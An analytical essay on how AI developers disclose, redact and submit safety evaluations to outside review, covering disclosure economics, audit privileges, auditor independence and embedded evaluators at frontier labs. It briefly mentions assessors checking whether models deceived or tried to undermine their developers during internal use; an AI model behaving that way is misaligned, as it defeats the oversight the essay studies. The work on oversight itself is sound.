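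Counting redactions would be easier than such a study because it doesn't require access to the hidden text, but it can't replace one. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began letting companies redact contracts filed as exhibits without getting its approval first. Researchers can compare the number of redactions before and after a change like this, ideally using companies that it didn't affect as a control group. If redactions rise only among the affected companies, the change probably caused the increase. But only someone who reads the redacted text can tell whether the extra redactions are overclaims or legitimate secrets that companies hadn't previously thought worth the paperwork.

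## How each arrangement changes what developers test, record and disclose

Developers know in advance who may read their evaluations, so they can change what they test and write down. Outside review could make them more open, because a bad excuse for secrecy is more likely to fail under review. It could also make them stop collecting results they wouldn't want others to read. Economists have worked out the first effect in some detail. The evidence on the second comes mostly from social media, cybersecurity and environmental law.

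### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, where 1 is the safest, and the scores are spread evenly. A developer can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. Readers who know nothing else about a silent developer might guess that its score is average, 0.5. Every developer with a higher score would then do better by publishing. Once they have all published, the silent developers must have scores below 0.5, so readers should lower their guess to 0.25. Now every silent developer above 0.25 wants to publish, and the guess keeps falling until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

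Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the argument in 1981. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains that the process can't stop halfway because, in these models, any group of silent companies includes one that would rather reveal itself. If AI developers behaved this way, laws requiring them to publish would be unnecessary.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that only 4 of 13 AI companies evaluated risks before releasing their models and reported the results on release. Good capability results help sell a model, whereas reports of risks could lead to lawsuits. California's publication rules have since taken effect, so some of these companies must now disclose more. But before then, public suspicion evidently hadn't forced the other nine to report results, and some may have had none.

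Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with bad evidence can pretend to have none, because a company that really has none can't prove it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this as the common reason unraveling fails in later models. Developers with legitimate secrets provide similar cover for those hiding bad scores, because readers can't tell the two apart.

To see how much cover, suppose a share q of developers have a good reason not to publish, whatever their scores. The rest publish unless silence makes them look better, so they hide every score below some cut-off, t. Four steps give the cut-off:

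1. The developers with a good reason have an average score of 1/2. They add q/2 to the total score of the silent group.
2. Among the rest, a fraction t have scores below t, and those scores average t/2. They add (1−q)t²/2.
3. The silent group is q + (1−q)t of all developers. Readers' best guess about any silent developer is the total from steps 1 and 2 divided by this share.
4. A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so readers' guess must equal t. Rearranging gives (1−q)t²/2 + qt − q/2 = 0.

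If q is 0.5, t is about 0.41. Out of 100 developers, 50 are silent for good reasons and about 21 because their scores are bad. Readers assume a score of about 0.41 for all 71, which is too low for the first group, whose average is 0.5, and about twice the average of the second.

If q is only 0.2, t falls to about 0.31. Of 100 developers, 20 are then silent for good reasons and about 25 are hiding bad scores. Fewer developers are silent in total, but a silent one is more likely to be hiding something. Even if only one developer in 100 had a good reason, about nine others would still stay silent to hide bad scores.

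Disclosure costs can also stop unraveling, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that they must outweigh the benefits of disclosure. The costs of publishing a training method could easily be that large, but those of publishing a filter's failure rate probably wouldn't be. The failure rate is published to inform customers, so losing those who dislike it doesn't count as a separate cost.

### How a reviewer removes the cover

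A reviewer can read the withheld results and certify which developers have good reasons for withholding them. Readers then judge the certified developers separately and can infer that the others have no good reason. For those others q is zero, so unraveling starts again.

To prevent most hiding of bad scores, the reviewer has to certify nearly every developer with good reasons for withholding results. Suppose 50 of 100 developers have good reasons but the reviewer certifies only 40 of them. Outsiders can't distinguish the other ten from the 50 without good reasons, so some of those 50 can still hide bad scores. Among these 60 developers, q (the share with good reasons) is one in six, which gives a cut-off of about 0.29. Around 14 developers then hide bad scores, compared with 21 without certification. A voluntary scheme would therefore only partly reduce hiding if some honest developers never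 joined.

Certification also has to be public to change what readers assume about a developer. METR's redaction summary statements can do this, but an official who reads the same passages and says nothing publicly does not affect those assumptions. A California judge's sealing order certifies a secret, but only if the document comes up in a lawsuit. Under self-classification, the developer vouches for itself, which is as easy for a developer with a bad score as for one with a good score.

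The example assumes that whether a developer has a good reason to withhold a result is unrelated to the score. In biology they are often related, because the more a model can help with a pathogen, the stronger the case for withholding the details. A certificate that the developer rightly withheld such a result shouldn't reassure anyone about the model, so the assessor needs to say separately that the result was worrying.

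### Whether people actually read silence as bad news

Unraveling also depends on readers being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender had private information and could choose whether to show it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Receivers, on average, weren't suspicious enough when senders withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions.

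Suppose instead that no developer in the example has a good reason for silence, but half of readers still assume that a silent developer is average. The other half correctly assume that it is hiding a bad score. If developers care about the average of the two guesses, the third of them that score below one third (the solution to t = 0.25 + t/4) will hide their scores.

People choosing an AI product are more like the players who got no feedback, since they rarely find out what a silent developer was hiding. Insurers and large corporate customers may learn faster. The experiment used an artificial game, so it can't show how many customers would misread a redaction in a safety report, but it suggests that labeling a gap, as California requires, isn't enough by itself. VoxEU's article on this research urged policymakers to help customers interpret silence. An assessor who said plainly that a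 missing result was bad would do that directly.

### Whether overclaiming pays

A developer that cares only about money will overclaim when the benefit is larger than the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. If publishing a bad filter score would lose the developer a $5 million contract, hiding the score pays even if the developer is certain to be caught, because California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the contract were worth $200,000, hiding the score would pay only if the chance of detection were below 20%. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be $50 million to deter the developer from hiding the score for the $5 million contract.

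This calculation leaves out some important costs. If the state also makes the developer publish the score in time for the customer to see it, the developer loses the contract as well as paying the fine. Overclaiming is then unprofitable if the chance of detection exceeds about 83% (5 ÷ 6). If news of the deception also cost the developer $20 million in other business, that threshold would fall to about 19% (5 ÷ 26). Under those assumptions, a regulator that checked a fifth of all redactions at random could deter this overclaim, provided it recognised the overclaim and announced it. If it kept its finding secret, it would lose most of that deterrent.

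Reputation is therefore probably a stronger deterrent than California's fine, but it works only if someone finds the overclaim and says so. Delay also weakens it, because a developer that has already signed the contract may not mind much if the score comes out a year later.

Much larger fines could push developers to disclose too much, because reviewers make mistakes. A developer that expected a $50 million fine whenever a reviewer disagreed with it might publish a dangerous biological detail to avoid the fine. Penalties should therefore apply only to claims that the developer knew were bad, and a state could let developers withdraw doubtful claims cheaply before anyone checks them.

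Polluters have responded to offers of lower fines for reporting their own violations. In the model in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008), a firm reports a violation only if the fine for doing so is lower than the usual fine multiplied by the chance of inspection. By that rule, an AI developer facing a 10% chance of inspection and a usual fine of $1 million would report a violation if the fine for doing so were below $100,000.

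In 1996 the EPA wrote to 22 small steel mills in the Midwest, offering reduced penalties for violations they disclosed and warning them that inspections would follow in 1997. Twelve disclosed violations and paid nothing to the EPA. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, also describe a three-month offer to rock-crushing companies in Missouri. Forty-five companies came forward and paid about $20,000 each on average. One that did not come forward later settled for about $400,000. Neither offer had a control group, and Stoner and Miller worked for the EPA, but the companies seem to have taken a credible threat of inspection seriously.

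### Research that companies stop doing

The same threat could lead a developer not to create the evidence at all. The most detailed allegations of this kind concern Meta. In 2021 an employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on harm to teenagers. That November, Nieman Lab's *After a flood of leaks, the company formerly known as Facebook* (2021) noted that the company was becoming more secretive, particularly in its research and integrity divisions.

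Jason Sattizahn, a researcher at Meta until 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that researchers in sensitive areas had to show lawyers their plans, data and reports at every stage (Sattizahn, 2025, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*). He alleged that Meta controlled which questions they could ask, had some recordings and notes destroyed, and had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them. He also said that after one of his studies found that many users of Meta's virtual reality headsets had experienced harm, the company removed questions about psychological harm from the research because it considered the answers too risky to know.

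Sattizahn (2025) said in later written answers that lawyers had edited nearly every report he published at Meta after the leak. Six current and former employees made similar allegations, according to *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*. Meta said it had changed its procedures to keep research accurate and high-quality. Savage (2025), another witness, replied that lawyers with that aim would have advised on methods instead of forbidding topics.

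Critics of the company make these claims, and they are contested, though a judge in the District of Columbia had separately found that Meta's lawyers advised employees to amend research on teenagers. Even if every allegation is true, Meta was reacting to a leak that exposed its research to Congress and the press. A company has much less to fear from a confidential reading by an official or assessor, so the case is better evidence of the effects of fearing publication and lawsuits than of the effects of review in general.

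In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled teenagers about the safety of its social networks, and a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, as Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* reports. Meta and YouTube planned to appeal, according to TechDefused. Internal research showed jurors what Meta had learned. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes a concern that other firms will cut back on sensitive research or limit access to it. TechDefused reports that experts have warned that OpenAI and Anthropic face similar trade-offs.

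This is still a prediction. Anthropic published another long risk report in August 2026, five months after the verdicts, so the verdicts didn't end such work. But nobody outside the company could tell whether it had dropped a test because of them.

There is better evidence that companies write less down. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers now lead companies' responses to cyberattacks, partly because their involvement is supposed to keep the findings confidential. The researchers interviewed lawyers, companies' security teams, forensic investigators and insurers, according to Baker (2022) in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that some lawyers said they had tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for example in red labels.

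Interviews can't establish how common this is, but the lawyers had little reason to invent something that doesn't reflect well on them. An engineer at an AI developer might similarly learn in a phone call that a filter misses 31 of 100 dangerous requests. Neither her replacement next year nor an auditor would have a record of it.

Lawyers took over this work because privilege might protect it. A rule that keeps some documents secret can therefore damage record-keeping, just as the threat of disclosure can. Promising confidentiality to encourage candid testing may also lead companies to rearrange their work to qualify.

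### What happened when states protected environmental audits

In the 1990s more than 20 American states made such a promise. Their environmental audit laws typically gave companies a privilege to withhold their own pollution audits from the public or regulators, and often gave them immunity from fines for violations they found and reported. Other states had only a policy of leniency, or nothing. If fear of disclosure had been stopping companies from auditing, the states with these laws should have had more audits.

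The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories in 1997 and 1998. Stoner and Miller give the results:

| | States with audit laws | States with audit policies | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Factories that had audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |

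The laws had no statistically significant effect on auditing and no visible effect on disclosure. About 90% of the factories that audited said that finding and correcting violations before inspectors did was a very important reason for auditing. Many factories that didn't audit worried that an agency would obtain the report and use it against them, even in states whose laws offered protection.

The EPA, which had opposed these laws for a decade, funded the survey but didn't write the questions. Only 41% of the factories responded. If the three groups were about the same size, the survey could easily have missed a true difference of five percentage points in auditing. The results still make the large effect that supporters of the laws predicted unlikely.

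In *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, Khanna and Diah (2011) reached a similar conclusion from data on large American companies. They found that the laws had no significant effect on self-auditing, and that facilities in states with an audit privilege complied less well with the Clean Air Act. Companies that had been inspected were more likely to audit themselves.

Guerrero and Innes found the opposite effect on pollution. They compared toxic emissions across 93 industries in all 50 states from 1989 to 2003, and estimated that an audit privilege reduced emissions by about 8% to 16%, depending on the model, while complete immunity from fines raised them by about 5% to 12%. They attribute the reduction to more auditing, but they measured only emissions and inspections, and the two studies that examined auditing found no increase. Other characteristics of the states that adopted a privilege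 could explain part of the result.

The studies disagree about secrecy, but none found that complete immunity helped, and Guerrero and Innes found that it did harm. A state that wants to encourage AI developers to test could therefore protect the record of a failed test while still punishing developers that don't correct the failure.

The chilling effect on self-testing may be stronger in AI than in pollution control. A factory that doesn't audit itself still expects an inspector to find the leak, whereas a developer that doesn't test whether its model can help with a pathogen may reasonably expect that nobody else will. Outside testing would give developers the same reason to test first, which is an argument for giving reviewers access to the model as well as to the documents.

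### A privilege for self-criticism

Companies have also asked judges to protect candid reviews of their own conduct under the self-critical analysis privilege. Unlike attorney-client privilege, it would cover the review itself, so a developer wouldn't need to involve a lawyer. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a court protected the minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patients' care. It reasoned that doctors wouldn't criticize colleagues openly if a patient's lawyer could use their words in a malpractice case. Most states have since protected such medical reviews by statute, according to Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

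Few courts have been as generous to ordinary businesses. In the leading case in the western states, *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the first mate of a Hawaiian cruise ship slipped on the deck and injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring-rope fitting and asked for the minutes of the ship's safety committee. The company gave him only heavily redacted excerpts. A trial judge let it withhold the rest, and the mate lost. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes.

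Courts that accept the privilege generally require that the company was criticizing itself, that the public has a strong interest in keeping such information flowing, and that disclosure would reduce the flow. The company must also have expected the document to stay confidential and kept it that way. The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether the privilege exists, because it thought routine safety reviews would fail the test anyway.

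The judges reasoned that companies rarely stop such reviews for fear of a lawsuit, because the reviews help them avoid accidents, lawsuits and a bad reputation. Carmakers kept testing their cars after a jury awarded very large damages against Ford based on an internal memo about the cost of safety. The judges also doubted that companies expected routine reviews to stay secret, since finding a hazard on a ship does little good if no one is told about it. The injured person also needs the reviews to show what the company knew.

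The reasoning fits the filter test well. A developer wants to know how often its filter fails, because customers will notice the failures and some may sue. The reasoning is less convincing for catastrophic risks. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, the damage would far exceed anything the developer could pay, so the developer bears only a small part of the harm that testing could prevent. But it would bear all the harm from an embarrassing test result. On that view, courts can't rely on developers to keep testing for rare disasters the way they can expect cruise lines to keep inspecting their decks.

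Other courts disagree about whether the privilege exists. The judge in *Morgan v. Union Pacific Railroad* complained of a "vast array of inconsistent decisions". Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* says the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, has acknowledged the privilege without adopting it. California's state courts reject it because only the legislature can create a privilege there, as LexPlug's *Cloud v. Superior Court* explains. Because developers can't count on the privilege when they decide whether to run a test, it does little to encourage testing.

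A legislature could write a clearer privilege. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model laws, proposed one for environmental audits. Its *Environmental Audit Privilege and Qualified Disclosure Act* would deny the privilege to companies that wilfully or repeatedly broke the law, and would let state authorities ask a judge to read a disputed audit in private. A similar law for AI would keep most test results away from people suing a developer but leave the state a way to reach them. The survivors in the invented bombing case might then never learn that the developer knew its filter was faulty.

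### Which reader developers fear most

How much a developer fears review depends on what the reviewer can do with a bad result, so the threat of a lawsuit probably discourages testing and note-taking more than confidential review by a regulator or an assessor does.

Even with an embedded assessor, developers may worry about what the public will learn. Keeping an assessment entirely private may make them more willing to take part, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Telling the public only that an assessment took place could lead people to take the developer's participation as evidence that its practices are sound, even though no one has vouched for its results.

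Developers may be especially reluctant to share the results of attempts to break their own safeguards, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. Those results are also among the most useful to outside experts, who can help find the remaining weaknesses. Some researchers therefore favor sharing general findings widely and keeping the details for trusted technical bodies, as participants did at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The participants also suggested protecting organisations from liability when they report a risk before fixing it. The environmental evidence is a reason not to make that protection unconditional. A developer could get a fixed period to repair a safeguard after reporting the problem, and lose the protection if it did nothing.

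### Requiring developers to look

The obvious response to all these worries is to make testing and record-keeping compulsory. SB 53 already does this in part, as does the EU's Code of Practice for developers that sign it.

Compulsory testing would help even if developers published none of the new results, because it would weaken the excuse that there is nothing to disclose. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) explains that silence looks worse when the silent party is more likely to have information. Suppose half of developers have no score because they never ran the test, and a new law reduces that to a fifth. The lowest score that developers would publish then falls from 0.41 to 0.31, so some developers that used to hide their scores would now publish them.

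But a duty to test doesn't determine how thoroughly the developer tests. If a filter misses 31% of dangerous requests, a test with five requests will find no failures about 16% of the time (0.69⁵). A developer could also choose easy requests, stop testing after good early results, or write that performance was "within expectations". Meta kept studying virtual reality after it allegedly dropped questions about psychological harm, and a law that only required research on users' safety might not have prevented it from dropping them.

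Requiring developers to test their models also strengthens the legal case for keeping the results secret. In *Dowling*, the Ninth Circuit thought it might be unfair to make a company give an opponent a damaging self-assessment that the government had forced it to write. This didn't help the cruise ship company in that case, because its safety reviews were voluntary. A developer sued over a model could argue that its evaluation should be protected because California or the EU required it. California's state courts would presumably reject that argument without a new statute, but a federal court elsewhere might accept it. A legislature that requires testing should therefore say in the same law whether people who sue can see the results.

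Regulators can close some of the gaps by setting a minimum number of trials and requiring developers to file a test plan before they start. Anyone comparing the plan with the final report could then see which tests were missing. A regulator or assessor that can run its own tests could also repeat a few of the developer's, which would make it riskier for a developer to run a deliberately weak test.

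None of this guarantees that a developer will have calculated a particular figure. The hypothetical developer knows that it monitors 40% of internal use because someone there decided to calculate it. If its lawyers had persuaded it not to, it would have no passage to redact and a court would have no figure to order it to disclose. A regulator that asked every developer for the same figure would at least learn which ones had never calculated it.

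## Whether reviewers stay independent and keep secrets

A reviewer has to convince the public that the developer doesn't control it, and convince the developer that its secrets are safe. Measures that help with one often hurt the other. A reviewer that works for several developers depends less on any one of them, but developers don't want to show their training methods to someone who will soon be reviewing a rival. The public would like someone other than the developer to pick the reviewer, but the developer wants to vet everyone who reads its secrets. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

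Evidence on how to keep reviewers independent is much better than evidence on how often they leak secrets. The best evidence on independence comes from factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the state regulator. Under rules meant to prevent cheating, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

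Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the system was largely corrupt anyway. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors didn't take all of them. The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of the factories followed new rules:

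1. Each factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew that the chance of one of these "back-checks" was 20%, but the visits were unannounced.
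4. In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

The researchers later sent the same agencies to a random sample of the factories under the old rules. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a very low one. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report, a rate of about 6%. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories made cuts.

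Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time. They reported more truthfully under the new rules, when the factory couldn't dismiss them and someone might check their work. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore can't explain the improvement.

The same problem could arise in Illinois, where AI developers will also choose and pay their own auditors. But the 29% figure doesn't predict the rate for AI, because Gujarat's auditors competed on price to write reports that the regulator barely read, while an organisation like METR has a public reputation to lose.

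Central payment would be the easiest part of the reform to copy. A state could charge each large developer a fee and pay the auditors itself. If ten developers each needed a second-level audit at about $1 million, the fees would have to raise about $10 million a year. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, along with standard terms that stop companies from picking the auditor most likely to favor them. Donations can also fund auditors. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to refuse developers' money, but it still needs developers to give it access.

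Random assignment requires a pool of qualified auditors, and very few are qualified to audit AI. If a state had accredited six and three had recently worked for the developer, it could still draw one of the other three at random. The developer could object to that auditor for a stated reason, such as weak security, and the state would decide, much as the European Commission does when a developer objects to one of its experts.

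A second team could also rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests. If the auditor had misreported five results, the second team would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of rerunning at least one of those tests. It's harder to check an auditor's opinion of a redaction this way, because two careful readers can honestly disagree about whether a passage would help an attacker, whereas a factory's emissions have a true value. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second reader would give them a reason to guess what that reader was likely to think. Pay based on accuracy is therefore better suited to test results than to redactions.

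Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules together, so they can't tell how much each contributed, though there is some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself. A state that adopted only central payment shouldn't expect the full effect. The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings. Even an accurate AI audit may change very little if nobody acts on it.

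### The argument over editorial control

None of Gujarat's four rules applies to the embedded evaluators that AI developers began inviting in 2026. These evaluators have instead had to negotiate their independence with each company.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters, and Sam Altman promised them employee-level access.

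On September 22 OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle gives a company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. OpenAI also said that assessors should control their findings and developers should be able to protect sensitive information. Those two principles conflict whenever the sensitive information is the evidence for a finding.

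The evaluators set out their minimum conditions that month in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. An evaluator needs all three because a company that can't edit a bad finding could instead steer the evaluator away from the evidence or refuse to invite it back. Random assignment would prevent much of the retaliation, since a developer can't drop an evaluator it didn't choose.

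At the end of September, executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page document didn't explain how the review should work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the next day, welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

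Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic announced the choice before settling what Faculty could see or how it would report. Faculty has relevant expertise, but in December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership to help businesses adopt Claude. The partnership doesn't show that Faculty will be lenient, but an assigned auditor with such a tie would probably have to step aside.

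In October, Reuters reported on the negotiations behind these announcements, citing unnamed people familiar with them. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working inside one company could carry information to a rival. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

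Anthropic replied that this wasn't an accurate account of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

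The contract clause is weak evidence of bad faith, because technology companies routinely ask partners not to publish their secrets. Anthropic's reply is more revealing, because it confirms that the company wants to approve some evaluators' reports. Anthropic would use that power over the firms with the shortest records, whose independence the public has the least reason to trust. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it could block the first report by its first embedded evaluator.

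OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed this was because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from staff, whatever the evaluators' contracts allow.

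### What assessors are allowed to see

By November the companies' critics were arguing less about who edits the reports and more about access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's agreements with the four assessors. The publication terms were better than those Reuters had described a month earlier, at least for Apollo and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control over its report. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, but Transluce can tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will also publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

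Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because a developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can, and Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. The committee can press OpenAI to fix a problem, but it belongs to the organisation under review, and the public would have to trust it to act.

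OpenAI gave assessors less access than Altman had promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

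The choice of questions also matters. Zvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Goodfire's work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve the models, which may be valuable but is closer to consulting than auditing.

*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said assessors had access to the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards), transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more.

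Neither of them named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so the size of the disagreement is unclear. Nightingale argued in a memo that the access was insufficient and that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

Nightingale has a point if Meinke's description is accurate. Apollo is supposed to assess, among other claims, whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use, and a single training run, however large, can't establish that they haven't. Full control over the text of a report is of little use to an assessor who hasn't seen the evidence. But people outside OpenAI know about this dispute while there is still time to settle it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called the right to explain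 the limits of Apollo's work publicly an essential part of the agreement. METR's spring pilot, by contrast, let companies leave without any announcement.

### How often reviewers leak

Courts, regulators and auditors have all let secrets out. During Apple's patent litigation with Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm failed to fully redact an expert report, and Samsung employees received confidential terms of Apple's licence with Nokia. In 2014 a magistrate judge ordered the firm to pay costs. In January 2021 the US federal courts announced an apparent compromise of their electronic filing system and began requiring people to file highly sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device.

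Hackers have also broken into regulators' computer systems. The European Medicines Agency disclosed a cyberattack in December 2020. The attackers took documents about Covid-19 vaccines and posted some of them online after altering some of the correspondence. In 2016 hackers got into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's filing system and took company announcements before they were public. The Commission later charged traders and others, alleging that trades based on the stolen announcements had made more than $4 million.

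The clearest case among auditors involved people changing jobs. Current and former staff of the US body that inspects accounting firms gave KPMG confidential lists of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect. Some had already moved to KPMG, and another hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The leaked secrets belonged to the inspectors, not to a company under review, but a reviewer who changed jobs could take a developer's training method to a rival in the same way.

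METR's two security incidents in 2026 are the closest example in AI, and METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information.

The record shows that every kind of reviewer can leak, but not how often. These are a few well-known cases from institutions that handle enormous numbers of confidential documents, and nobody can count the leaks that went unnoticed. METR's record covers only a few years. Reviewers also need to be compared with developers, whose secrets aren't perfectly safe either. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details about its technology, as *The New York Times* reported a year later.

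Every leak above came from a hacker, a careless lawyer or someone with a job to gain, and none came from a reviewer publishing its conclusions. This evidence supports strict rules on copying and storing documents, and on moving to a rival. Because approval over a finished report would not stop a hacker, the leaks give developers much less reason to demand it.

### Protections and what they cost the review

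The safest way to share a document is often to have the reviewer read it at the developer's office. A reading room, or a company laptop that never leaves the building, protects the material even if the reviewer's own systems are insecure. METR and Redwood worked this way when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system. However, this arrangement limits the reviewer's time and tools. The three investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days at OpenAI and so many transcripts that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones. More days at the office would have helped the investigators without any data leaving the building.

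A developer that owns the reviewer's laptop could also see what the reviewer searches for and might prepare its answers to match. The EU lets its regulator have logging switched off for this reason. A contract could give an assessor the same right, or at least keep the logs from the team under review.

According to Reuters, the companies have also discussed having their employees observe embedded evaluators at work. An observer can stop someone from photographing source code. But an engineer is unlikely to admit that a safeguard test was badly run while a colleague takes notes, especially after the dismissals in October. Developers could reasonably have observers present when evaluators handle code or model weights, but not during interviews.

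Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Applying the ban to individuals would do little harm, because an organisation could send different people to each company. Applying it to whole organisations would be much worse. It would protect secrets, but it would also prevent the comparisons between developers that make a shared reviewer useful, and it would make each evaluator less independent by leaving it reliant on a single company for access.

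Brundage and colleagues would instead require cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include a section on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The KPMG case shows the danger of such moves, but the field is young, and many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them. A two-year ban would exclude many of the best candidates, so a shorter ban, or one that covers only reviews of the former employer, may be a better compromise.

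Developers also want to vet reviewers. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate concerns, but a company could also use its approval to keep out a persistent critic. An outside body that vetted people against published criteria would give the developer the same protection. Government security clearances are one way to do this, and they make sense for reading a pathogen protocol. But they can take months and usually exclude foreigners, so they are hard to justify when the reviewer only needs to see a filter's failure rate.

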